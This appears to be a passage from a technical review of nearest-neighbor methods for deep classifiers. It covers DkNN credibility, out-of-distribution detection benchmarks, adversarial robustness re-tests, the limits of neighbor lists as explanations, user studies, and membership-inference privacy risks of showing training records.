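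The difference between the two squared distances is a sum over features. Suppose the input is (0, 0), the winning class's deciding example is (1, 0), and the other class's is (1, 3). The squared distances are 1 and 10. The first feature contributes $1 - 1 = 0$ to the difference and the second contributes $9 - 0 = 9$, so the second feature accounts for the whole decision. The full method spreads the attribution over several examples near the deciding ones.

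Bley and colleagues tested their method on 11 tabular and image datasets by removing features in order of importance and recording how soon the classification changed. On nine of the datasets, it beat both single-feature removal and SHAP, which removes features in many combinations. On chest X-rays it scored 0.19, compared with 0.88 for single-feature removal and 0.85 for SHAP (lower is better). They suggest that single-feature removal does badly because removing one feature often can't change a k-NN label, much as removing one word from a redundant review changes no votes.

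To apply this method to DkNN, researchers would have to trace the importance of hidden activations back to the words, a step these experiments did not include. Attributions based on neighbors can also be unstable. *Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) scores each feature by how much farther the input is from examples of the other class than from examples of its own. The paper compares the explanations of an input with those of slightly altered versions on five tabular datasets. The k-NN explanations were less consistent on average than those for random forests or neural networks.

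Redundant features require a different kind of explanation. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, study "sufficient reasons", sets of features that guarantee a classification whatever values the other features take. If any one of four phrases were enough to make a review positive, each would be a sufficient reason, even though leave-one-out would give all four an importance of zero. This guarantee is hard to meet because it must also hold for combinations of features that never occur in real data.

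Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a k-NN decision is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. With Euclidean distance and a fixed $k$, efficient algorithms can find a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped, as well as the smallest change to the input that alters the classification. For a single-neighbor classifier of handwritten digits, Barceló and colleagues turned a 4 into a 9 by changing 13 of its 784 black-or-white pixels.

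## How neighbor evidence responds to unfamiliar and altered inputs

The conformal guarantee does not cover letters shown to a digit classifier or images altered to cause errors, so researchers have tested how credibility responds to both.

### Credibility on unfamiliar inputs

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on two kinds of out-of-distribution input. For the first, they gave the MNIST network images from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, and gave the SVHN network photographs from CIFAR-10. For the second, they rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. Networks classify rotated images poorly unless they have trained on rotated images.

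| Network | Unfamiliar input | Mean DkNN credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

Papernot and McDaniel conclude that credibility is better calibrated than softmax confidence on unfamiliar inputs. But the table compares credibility, a p-value, with softmax confidence, a probability, and the two have different scales. With ten classes, softmax confidence can't fall below 10%, while credibility can be 0. Softmax confidence was also above 80% for almost all ordinary test images, whereas *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* reports an average credibility of only 66% on ordinary MNIST digits.

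A detector needs a threshold that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and it is hard to judge that separation from averages. Because softmax confidence can't be below 10%, an average of 33% means that at most a third of the letters had a confidence of 80% or more. A threshold of 80% would therefore have caught at least two thirds of the letters while rejecting few real digits. The average credibility of 6% is a weaker guarantee, since up to 60% of the letters could have had a credibility of 10% or more. We therefore can't conclude from these averages that DkNN was the better detector, though it may well have been.

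Card and colleagues compared the credibility of a softmax model, computed from predicted probabilities, with that of a DWAC, computed from summed weights. They trained both models on six of the seven forest types in Covertype and used the seventh, krummholz (stunted trees near the tree line), as the unfamiliar class. Mean credibility on krummholz was 0.9 for the softmax model and 0.2 for the DWAC.

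On ordinary data, credibility ranges roughly evenly from 0 to 1 and averages about 0.5, so the softmax model's credibility score marked the unknown forest, krummholz, as more typical than most known forest. Both models labeled almost all of it spruce or fir. Krummholz tends to grow at higher altitudes than spruce and fir, so any softmax score that rises with altitude would have kept rising. The summed weight fell because few training examples were close to the krummholz examples.

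The DWAC's advantage was smaller on images. When Card and colleagues tested models trained on Fashion MNIST with MNIST digits, both models gave most digits low credibility, though the DWAC's scores were closer to zero. With CIFAR-10 models and images from the Tiny Images dataset, the two did about equally well. CIFAR-10's photographs come from Tiny Images, so some of the supposedly unfamiliar images probably showed familiar classes. The models in these comparisons differ in both network and score, so it is unclear how much of the gain on Covertype came from each.

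### Detection by distance to the k-th neighbor

DkNN counts the neighbors' labels and ignores their distances. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, do the reverse: they ignore the labels and use only the distance. Their detector takes the representation $\phi(x)$ just before the softmax head, scales it to length 1, and measures how far it is from its $k$-th nearest training example $z_{(k)}$:

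$$z = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}, \qquad r_k(z) = \|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

The detector flags the input as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, which requires no examples of unfamiliar data. Like a credibility threshold of 0.05, this rule rejects about 5% of familiar inputs.

A large distance indicates a low density of training data. If $k$ of the $n$ training vectors lie within $r_k$ of the input, the density there is roughly

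$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{c\,n\,r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

where $m$ is the length of the vectors and $c$ is a constant. The exponent is $m-1$ because vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues prove that a distance threshold gives the same decisions as the optimal rule based on this density estimate. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions. In practice, an unknown animal is more likely to appear near the known animals than in a random direction.

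When the vectors were not scaled, the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar in the ImageNet test rose by 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to produce longer vectors, which can be far apart even if they point in similar directions. For example, two vectors of length 20 that point 10 degrees apart are 3.5 units apart. Two vectors of length 5 would have to point 41 degrees apart to be that far apart.

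The next table gives the share of unfamiliar images that passed as familiar when 95% of familiar images passed. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class mean, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 network | ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 67.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| k-th neighbor | 29.2% | 54.7% |
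| k-th neighbor, after supervised contrastive training | 11.1% | 38.5% |

The k-th neighbor detector had a better ImageNet average than softmax confidence only because of one of the four test sets, which contained images of textures. It wrongly accepted 11% of those images, compared with 68% for softmax confidence. On the other three sets it did slightly worse, wrongly accepting an average of 69%, compared with 67%. Supervised contrastive training helped on every ImageNet set except textures.

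Detection also needs much less storage than explanation. With a random 1% of the ImageNet training images and $k$ reduced from 1,000 to 10, the pass rate after contrastive training was 39.2%, almost the same as with the full set. A user who wants to see the most similar cases, however, would miss most of them in a 1% sample.

### Standing in recent benchmarks

Many recent comparisons use OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into "near" and "far" sets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 among the near sets for a network trained on CIFAR-100, and digits and textures among the far sets. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that the k-th neighbor distance did best on both near and far sets in OpenOOD's own comparison of detectors for already trained networks.

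It no longer leads, and the combined method introduced in *COMBOOD* beat it in most tests. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared 11 detectors on 11 ImageNet networks and six kinds of CIFAR-100 network. The table shows four of the detectors. Each figure is the percent chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one.

| Detector | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
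|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 77.2 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| k-th neighbor | 76.1 | 89.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 92.3 | 75.4 | 81.2 |
| VarRatio | 82.0 | 93.8 | 76.5 | 82.8 |

The k-th neighbor distance beat softmax confidence on far images but not on near ones. Averaged over all test sets, it ranked sixth of 11 on ImageNet and second on CIFAR-100, even though Lee and Kang used the test results to choose its best $k$ for each network. Mahalanobis++ computes Mahalanobis distance on vectors scaled to length 1, so the scaling that Sun and colleagues found essential for neighbors also helps Mahalanobis distance. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, compares the distance to the nearest class mean with the variance of the distances to all class means. Lee and Kang's comparison does not include DkNN's credibility or DWAC's summed weights.

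Benchmark scores can also be too high if a detector has been fitted to unfamiliar data. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to samples from the same unfamiliar dataset they tested it on, then repeated the test after fitting it without that dataset. The score fell from 98.9 to 91.7 on ImageNet and from 94.5 to 74.7 on CIFAR-100, because the detector had mostly learned to recognize particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a designated validation dataset barely inflated the scores, so choosing $k$ this way is probably harmless.

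How well the k-th neighbor distance detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the network. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), its average score on ImageNet was 82.5 with a ResNet-50 and 71.1 with the smaller MobileNet-V2. On the nature photographs of iNaturalist, the same change of network lowered the score from 86.8 to 62.3. *CORE* (2026) found that representation-based detectors have the largest performance gap between convolutional networks and transformers. It also notes that hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbors of many others, can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar.

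Neighbor distances can only reflect differences that the representation preserves. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, neighbor distances in DINOv2's representations scored 93.0 at detecting CIFAR-10 images, but they were unreliable for corrupted photographs. DINOv2 gives a corrupted image nearly the same representation as its clean version, so its neighbors stay close. Missing the corruption is a failure if the user wants to detect a dirty lens, but not if the classifier still recognizes the object and that is all the user needs.

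*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the more general objection that these detectors test whether an input's representation is unusual, not whether the input comes from a different source. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may discard whatever distinguishes a fox from a dog, in which case no choice of distance or $k$ can recover it.

### Altered images and the original robustness claim

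Adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that cause errors, usually still look to a person like what they originally showed. Researchers limit the size of the alteration. A common limit allows no pixel to change by more than $\varepsilon$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

$$\max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

An attacker deliberately searches for adversarial examples, whereas letters and rotated digits are unfamiliar by accident. A defense against adversarial examples therefore has to work even when the attacker knows about it.

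Papernot and McDaniel first altered the images with three standard methods that target the ordinary network and ignore the neighbor search. The table gives the network's accuracy on these images, followed by DkNN's.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 27.1% / 54.9% | 9.3% / 28.6% | 12.3% / 22.3% |
| Basic iterative | 0.7% / 16.8% | 4.7% / 17.9% | 6.5% / 13.6% |
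| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% / 94.4% | 4.7% / 80.5% | 3.0% / 74.5% |

DkNN recovered some correct labels because an altered image's neighbors at the first layers often still belong to its true class. It did best against the Carlini–Wagner method, which looks for a very small change to the image that alters the network's decision. Such a small change probably replaces few of the image's neighbors.

DkNN still misclassified most of the images altered by the basic iterative method, but Papernot and McDaniel's main claim was that low credibility reveals such errors. Credibility was below 0.5 for most altered images, while softmax confidence in the wrong class was often above 0.9 for the first two methods. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. But a threshold of 0.5 could also reject up to about half of all ordinary inputs.

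In a further test, Papernot and McDaniel altered images using an attack that accounted for the neighbor search. It changed DkNN's prediction for 19.6% of MNIST images with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and 70.0% of SVHN images with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. They argue that DkNN was still robust because the successful alterations made the images ambiguous or turned them into the wrong digit. They show a selection of these images but don't measure how people would label them. If people still read many of the altered house numbers correctly, the attack's 70% success rate is a serious weakness in DkNN.

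### The re-test on MNIST

Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner re-tested DkNN in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, using alterations designed to mislead its neighbor search. Alterations limited to $\varepsilon = 0.2$ reduced accuracy on MNIST from 98.83% to 17.44%, and those limited to $\varepsilon = 0.3$ reduced it to zero. Papernot and McDaniel's own test, repeated with the 0.2 limit, left accuracy at 88.91%. Much of DkNN's apparent robustness on MNIST therefore came from the weakness of the earlier test.

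Credibility averaged 0.66 on ordinary digits and 0.10 on the altered digits that DkNN misclassified. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every input with a credibility below 0.1, 28% of altered images still passed with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and 43% with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. If the 28% refers only to misclassified images, about 23% of all test digits had an altered version that DkNN both misclassified and accepted. The alterations were not designed to raise credibility, so alterations designed to raise it might pass more often.

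The threshold of 0.1 also lowered accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, counting rejected inputs as errors. By construction, this threshold rejects up to about 10% of ordinary inputs, and rejecting a random 10% would have lowered accuracy to 88.9%. The observed loss therefore does not indicate a special weakness in DkNN, although Sitawarin and Wagner describe it as significant for such an easy task. The accepted predictions remained at least 98.7% accurate. A threshold of 0.01 would lower accuracy by at most about one percentage point but would accept more altered images.

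By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.1 should reject at most slightly more ordinary images on SVHN and GTSRB than on MNIST. Harder datasets can have fewer images with very high credibility, but the share below 0.1 can't be much more than 10% if the calibration images come from the same source. This counts against Sitawarin and Wagner's expectation that a threshold would be even less attractive on SVHN and GTSRB because more ordinary images there have low credibility.

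Despite their results, Sitawarin and Wagner consider credibility a more robust signal of alteration than softmax confidence. They give no softmax detection rate to support this. In the original experiments, softmax confidence was often above 0.9 on misclassified images, which is consistent with their view, but those alterations targeted the softmax network, not DkNN.

*Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) offers some further support for credibility. It looked for altered digits that DkNN would misclassify with high credibility. Reaching a credibility of 0.275 took an average change of 3.39, measured as Euclidean distance from the original image, and reaching 1 took 4.03. The paper describes changes of this size as clearly visible and containing features of the wrong digit. It calls credibility "potentially a good metric" for filtering altered MNIST images,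 but says a stronger test might overturn this.

However, being able to see the alterations offers little protection. Those in the 2019 re-test had an average size of 3.48 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, yet they usually spread over the whole image and left the digit readable. A person might notice the noise, but an automatic system that accepts the image would still act on the wrong label.

Papernot and McDaniel's claim holds best for alterations made without DkNN in mind, where the neighbor vote recovers some correct labels and many of the remaining errors have low credibility. DkNN's predictions are not robust against someone who knows how it works. Most of the altered digits in the re-test still have low credibility, so credibility can help decide which inputs a person should check, but it isn't enough on its own to protect against deliberate tampering.

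## What a list of neighbors does not explain

Papernot and McDaniel also proposed neighbors as explanations that people can read, and tested them on a known mistake. A ResNet trained on ImageNet labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball". Stock and Cissé had presented this mistake as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten "basketball" training images closest to the photograph in the last hidden layer. The images showed seven Black players and three white ones. The basketballs were similar in color to the football and were often in the air near the top of the picture. Many players wore white, as Obama did, and held their arms in a similar position.

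Cropping the football out of the photograph of Obama changed the label to "racket". The nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players who wore white, had a hand in the air and, like Obama, stood in front of a green background.

### Several possible causes and one intervention

The basketball players fit at least four explanations of the mistake: skin color, the ball, the pose and the clothing. The number of Black players is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 70% of ImageNet's basketball photographs show Black players, ten chosen at random would include seven such photographs on average, whatever the network was responding to.

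The crop is more informative because the label changed while Obama's skin color and pose stayed the same, so those features alone were not enough to produce "basketball". This supports Papernot and McDaniel's conjecture that the ball played an important part, but it isn't conclusive, because cropping also changes the framing and removes some of the background.

The crop does not rule out racial bias either, since the network might need both a ball and dark skin to predict "basketball". Changing only the skin color in the full photograph would test that. Papernot and McDaniel therefore describe the ball as a possible additional cause. The neighbors' skin color is weak evidence of what caused a prediction, because the tennis players were all white although the man in the photograph was the same.

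### Which features made the cases similar

A distance combines hundreds or thousands of activations into one number, so it doesn't show which features made two examples close. Card and colleagues concede that DWAC's weights have the same limitation.

Sometimes a reader can work out which shared feature made the neighbors close. For the question title "Drupal 6 dynamic menu item", the nearest titles that Card and colleagues show are about calendar views, output blocks and user roles. They have little in common except the word "Drupal", so that word is the most likely reason. Obama's neighbors had too many things in common for this to work. Barceló and colleagues add that neighbors with many features may be too complex for people to interpret.

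Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, narrow down which features an image shares with its neighbors by matching parts of the images. Their method takes the 50 nearest training images, divides each into 49 patches, and re-ranks the images by the five best-matching pairs of important patches. It then assigns the most common label among the 20 highest-ranked images. In one case, plain k-NN labeled an ibex "parachute" because the photograph had clouds and blue sky like those in parachute scenes. The patch method matched mostly the animal and gave the right label.

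The marked patches help determine the ranking, so they are part of the decision. But the first 50 images still come from a comparison of whole images, and a match between two patches doesn't show whether color or shape was responsible. The version that handled the ibex correctly was slightly less accurate than k-NN on ImageNet (74.4% against 74.8%) and clearly less accurate on birds (83.3% against 85.5%).

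### Similarity and influence

A training example can be close to an input without having affected the prediction. Its influence is the change in the loss on that input when the network trains without it:

$$I(i) = \ell(z;\,\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z;\,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights learned from all the data, and $\theta_{-i}$ denotes the weights learned without example $i$. If the training data contain two copies of the nearest image, removing one may change almost nothing because the other remains. But a distant, unusual example may have changed the weights a lot.

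Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, compared similarity with estimated influence. The influence estimate is the dot product of two gradient vectors, adjusted for the curvature of the loss. The vectors describe how the input and the training example would each change the weights. The score depends on their lengths as well as their directions. If the input's vector has length 1, a training example whose vector has length 1 and points the same way scores 1, while one whose vector has length 100 and a cosine similarity of only 0.02 scores 2.

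On CIFAR-10, a few images with very long gradient vectors ranked as the most influential for many different inputs, regardless of class. These images may have had a large effect on training, but they make poor examples of similar cases. A list of neighbors shows which training examples are similar to the input, not necessarily which ones influenced the prediction. Only retraining without the neighbors, as Yadav and Chaudhuri did, tests their influence directly.

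### Tests of similarity-based explanations

Hanawa and colleagues proposed minimum requirements for explanations by similar examples. Their randomization test ranks all training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained network and once with random weights. If the two rankings are alike, the explanation depends little on what the network learned.

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance passed the model randomization test when Hanawa and colleagues computed them on the last hidden layer. Both failed when computed on the activations of all hidden layers joined into one vector, where scores from trained and randomly initialized networks had correlations above 0.7 on some datasets. DkNN searches each layer separately, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. But it is a reason for caution about neighbors from early layers, because even random layers can preserve much of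 the similarity between raw inputs.

The other two tests check the highest-ranked training example. In the class test, its label must match the prediction. For the subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues merged the original classes at random into two groups and trained a network to tell the groups apart. The highest-ranked example must come from the same original class as the input. The table gives average success rates.

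| Measure | Class test | Subclass test |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, raw input | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Cosine similarity, last hidden layer | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine similarity, all hidden layers | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Influence function | 37.2% | 30.9% |
| Cosine similarity of loss gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% |

Nearest neighbors found in the last hidden layer were much more likely than those found in the raw input to belong to the right class, but hardly more likely to belong to the right subclass. Class collapse would have this effect. In a network that only separates animals from vehicles, for example, a cat's nearest neighbor could easily be a frog.

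Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, but its near-perfect class score is partly built in. For logistic regression, they show that it equals

$$\cos(r, r') \times \cos(x, x')$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the inputs, and $r$ and $r'$ are the predicted probabilities minus 1 for the given label. With two classes, the first factor is exactly 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. If all the inputs have positive cosine similarity, as images with positive pixel values do, every example with the predicted label ranks above every example with the other label.

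The class test also counts a neighbor with a different label as a failure. Hanawa and colleagues want to avoid explanations that look illogical, because they may lead users to ignore a model that is right. But such a neighbor may be the most useful one to someone checking a decision. A method that returned only supporting examples would pass the test perfectly, yet it would give no warning of a mistake.

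### Changing how the neighbors are found

The neighbors depend on the choice of layer and distance measure. Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, show a digit and a traffic sign for which cosine similarity and Euclidean distance pick different nearest images. Their own method avoids choosing a layer or a distance:

1. It designs a small pattern, the trigger, that barely affects the network's outputs when added to training images.
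2. It fine-tunes the network to put the input in an extra class when the trigger is present. Other images should keep their labels with or without the trigger.
3. It adds the trigger to each stored image and ranks the images by their probability of being in the extra class.

When the input moves toward the extra class, images that the network processes similarly should move with it. Ghosh and colleagues added noise to images from four datasets, and the method found each image's stored copy more consistently than the other methods did. They also used ChatGPT-4o to judge how well the retrieved images matched the input.

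These tests measure stability and resemblance, but neither property shows that the retrieved images explain the original decision. The ranking comes from a network that the method has modified, and someone has to choose the strength of the trigger. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a slightly altered input stays in the extra class. They conclude that its neighbors stay the same, but their proof does not cover how the ranking changes when the method fine-tunes the network again for that input.

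### Neighbors outside the list

Both lists in the Obama example contained only images of the predicted class, so they could not show any disagreement. The same was true of the k-NN explanations that Nguyen and colleagues tested, in which 20 neighbors voted but users saw at most five, all from the winning class. If a label won with only two votes, which is possible when there are many classes, users saw those two images and none of the other 18, although the display did give the vote share as a confidence of 10%.

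A short list of nearest neighbors can mislead even when it is drawn from all classes. If the nearest five of 20 neighbors are cats and the other 15 are dogs, the classifier predicts dog, but a list of the first five shows only cats. DWAC's short lists have the same weakness, since the examples they omit also carry weight.

*PCNN* (2023) measured how seeing neighbors from several likely classes affected people's decisions about whether a classifier had identified a bird correctly.

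| | Neighbors from the top class | Neighbors from several likely classes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions accepted | 85.2% | 64.8% |
| Correct judgments overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Correct judgments when the classifier was wrong | 22.3% | 49.3% |

When people saw neighbors from only one class, they accepted more than three quarters of the wrong predictions. Seeing neighbors from several classes made them more skeptical of both wrong and correct predictions. If half the predictions are wrong, about a third of the additional rejections are of correct predictions.

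### Whether neighbors help people

Predicting what a classifier will do is one test of whether someone understands it. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label images as related to baseball. One group also saw each image's four nearest neighbors on a two-dimensional map of the network's features. In the last block of 20 images, people in this group predicted an average of 14.3 labels correctly, compared with 12.8 in the other group.

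The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 images, so anyone who recognized baseball and always expected it to be right would have scored 14. This makes the improvement less impressive. Neighbors helped when their classes matched the classifier's answer and tended to hurt when they didn't. They also made people worse at labeling the images themselves. This group's accuracy fell from 98.9% before they saw neighbors to 93.4% in the last block.

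Correcting a model's mistakes is a different task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, judged people's incomes or professions, first alone and then with a model's prediction and an explanation. The explanation showed either important features or the two nearest training examples, with their true labels and the model's predictions for them.

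| Task | No AI | Important features | Two neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The model was right on 62.5% of these cases, so people with neighbors did better than either the model or people alone. Much of the benefit seems to have come from seeing the model's mistakes on similar cases. In the published counts, participants were right in 20 of the 23 decisions where the model was wrong about the person and both neighbors, but in only 9 of the 33 where it was wrong about the person and right about both neighbors.

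A list with only the neighbors' true labels would lack this signal. The study was small and exploratory. It used random forests and chose neighbors by their input features, so the result may not hold for neighbors chosen by a network's hidden-layer representations.

The closest neighbors may not be the most useful to show. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) asked 98 people to check a network's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Half of the 36 labels were wrong. One group saw three neighbors chosen by k-NN, and the other saw three images chosen because they resembled a typical member of the predicted class.

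People who saw the typical images judged 70% of the labels correctly and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for the k-NN group. They were better at spotting wrong labels and about equally willing to accept correct ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the examples.

The typical images were farther from the input than the k-NN neighbors were. The formula that ranks them compares each candidate with the class's typical image and doesn't use the input. These images are therefore less informative about how the network processed a particular digit, but they make it easier to notice when the network has put a digit in the wrong class.

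Other evidence on explanations by example is mixed. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that they often made people rely more on AI predictions, including wrong ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists became more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the individual case than with general prototypes. Prototypes are not a case's nearest neighbors, so this result applies only indirectly to neighbor lists.

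User studies are expensive, so Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested whether language models could stand in for the participants. They repeated five human studies, including the income task with two neighbors, using 14 models, and compared how people and models ranked the explanations. The models' results generally agreed in direction with the human ones. But at least two of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three matches the human order one time in six. They recommend using the method to complement human studies, not to replace them.

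### When the neighbors make the decision

Some of these objections are weaker for a classifier that predicts from its neighbors, such as k-NN or a DWAC, because its last step computes the prediction from the full list. The layer and the distance are part of the classifier's definition, so a list from another layer would describe a different classifier. One can also calculate exactly how changing a stored example's label would affect the vote.

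k-NN can be nearly as accurate as a softmax head, even on ImageNet. With the same ResNet-50 features, Nguyen and colleagues measured 74.8% accuracy for k-NN and 76.1% for the softmax head.

The list can also help improve such a classifier. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) recommends looking at the neighbors of misclassified validation examples, which often suggest a better distance or set of features. Unlike a plain list, DWAC also provides weights, and low weights indicate an unfamiliar input even when the nearest images look similar to it.

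A list of neighbors shows how the votes produced a label, but not why those examples were close to the input. One test image shows a hen with a small patch designed to make classifiers predict "toaster". The k-NN classifier makes that mistake, and its supporting neighbors fully account for the vote. They also suggest that the patch caused the error, which someone could check by removing it and classifying the image again.

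## What displaying training examples discloses about the people in them

In medicine or lending, the training examples in a neighbor list are records of real people. To explain its prediction about the cleaner, the DWAC trained on census data would show the records of five people who each reported capital gains of $99,999. Card and colleagues consider DWAC best suited to settings where users may inspect the training data, such as social science research. They concede that its advantages shrink where privacy is a concern.

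The most direct leak is the displayed record, which shows any reader a person's features and label. The label may be a diagnosis or a loan default. Removing names only partly protects people, because an unusual combination of age, job and income can be enough to recognize someone.

The neighbor list may also reach people who were not meant to see it. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and some of these attacks start from a report that someone else has shared or lost. A leaked neighbor list from one patient's file would also expose several other patients.

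### How a record reveals its own membership

The indirect leak is membership inference, working out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. This can harm the person even if the record's contents are already known. If everyone in a dataset has diabetes, for example, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis.

When someone submits a record that is also stored as a training example, the network computes the same vector for both. The distance is zero, so DWAC gives the stored record a weight of $\exp(0) = 1$, the highest possible. In DkNN, the two have a cosine similarity of 1 at every layer, so the stored record appears in every layer's neighbor list unless many other examples tie with it. Locality-sensitive hashing doesn't prevent this, because identical vectors always get the same code.

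A displayed weight of 1 is strong evidence that the person being classified is in the training set. It is not proof, because two people can have identical recorded features, and a network can place different inputs at almost the same point. In the census example, the more typical person had several neighbors whose weights would round to 1. The cleaner's neighbors all had clearly lower weights, so a weight of 1 would stand out on her list. Membership is therefore easiest to recognize for unusual people. Absence is easier to establish than membership, because if the largest weight is well below 1, that exact record is not stored.

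DkNN's vote counts can reveal whether a record was in the training set, even if nobody sees the neighbors. When a stored record is submitted as a query, it adds one vote for its own label at each layer. With four layers and 75 neighbors per layer, that is 4 votes out of 300, which is normally too few to notice. But if no other neighbor has that label, the count is 4 instead of 0.

Most membership inference depends on a model behaving differently on its training examples than on new ones. The review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names overfitting as a main cause. A neighbor list can reveal membership even without overfitting, because a record is at distance zero from itself in any network.

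### Measurements on explanations that return training records

Oksuz and colleagues do not include sets of nearest neighbors in their list of explanation types. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) reports the closest detailed measurements. It studies influence functions, which return the most influential training records rather than the most similar ones.

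Shokri and colleagues trained logistic regression models on three datasets: photographs of dogs and fish, census records (Adult), and records of diabetic patients (Hospital). They requested an explanation for every training record and checked whether the explanation included that record. The table shows how often it did.

| Dataset | Training records | 1 record shown | 5 shown | 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
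| Dog/Fish | 1,800 | 16% | 24% | 28% |
| Adult | 2,000 | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Hospital | 2,000 | 33% | 63% | 75% |

These identifications are certain, since the record itself appears in the explanation. Membership tests did no better than guessing when Shokri and colleagues instead explained neural networks on the Adult and Hospital datasets by scoring each feature's importance. Neighbor lists would probably reveal more members than influence functions do, because a record is always its own nearest neighbor but often isn't the record with the most influence on its own prediction.

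Some groups were much more exposed than others. The next table gives the figures for explanations with five records.

| Group | Share of dataset | Revealed in group | Revealed in whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Dog/Fish) | 0.6% | 84% | 24% |
| Children under 10 (Hospital) | 0.2% | 100% | 63% |
| Asian American patients (Hospital) | 0.6% | 70% | 63% |
| Hispanic patients (Hospital) | 2% | 61% | 63% |
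| Asian and Pacific Islander people (Adult) | 3% | 40% | 21% |
| Black people (Adult) | 10% | 16% | 21% |
| People under 20 (Adult) | 5% | 1% | 21% |

Shokri and colleagues conclude that minorities are at higher risk but call the findings preliminary. The smallest groups contain very few records, such as the four children who make up 0.2% of the Hospital data. The exceptions also suggest that group size isn't the only factor. Almost nobody under 20 in the census data earned more than $50,000, so a model can predict this group's income from age without depending on any single record. The most exposed records seem to be those that the rest of the data predicts poorly. Among the photographs, these included one of a bear and one of a beaver, each eating fish and labeled "fish".

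Shokri and colleagues also measured how much of a dataset someone could recover with many carefully chosen queries. They recovered 99.4% of the photographs but only 4.6% of the Adult records and 4.0% of the Hospital records. The number of features limits this method, and each photograph had 2,048 features, compared with 104 for each Adult record and 127 for each Hospital record. With 1,000 random queries that each returned ten records, they recovered less than 2% of the photographs.

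Neighbor lists may expose people in a different pattern, since hubs would appear in many people's lists and isolated records would rarely appear in anyone else's. But the lists could still expose members of a small group if the network places them close together. If the only four children among 2,000 patients were each other's nearest neighbors, a five-record list for any new child would probably include all four. By comparison, an average adult's record would appear in only about one in 400 lists for other adults.

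### Showing only weights and labels

Card and colleagues propose showing only the neighbors' weights and labels when the training data must stay hidden. The user can still see whether the labels agree and how unusual the input is, but can no longer check what the neighbors have in common, such as the capital gains in the cleaner's case.

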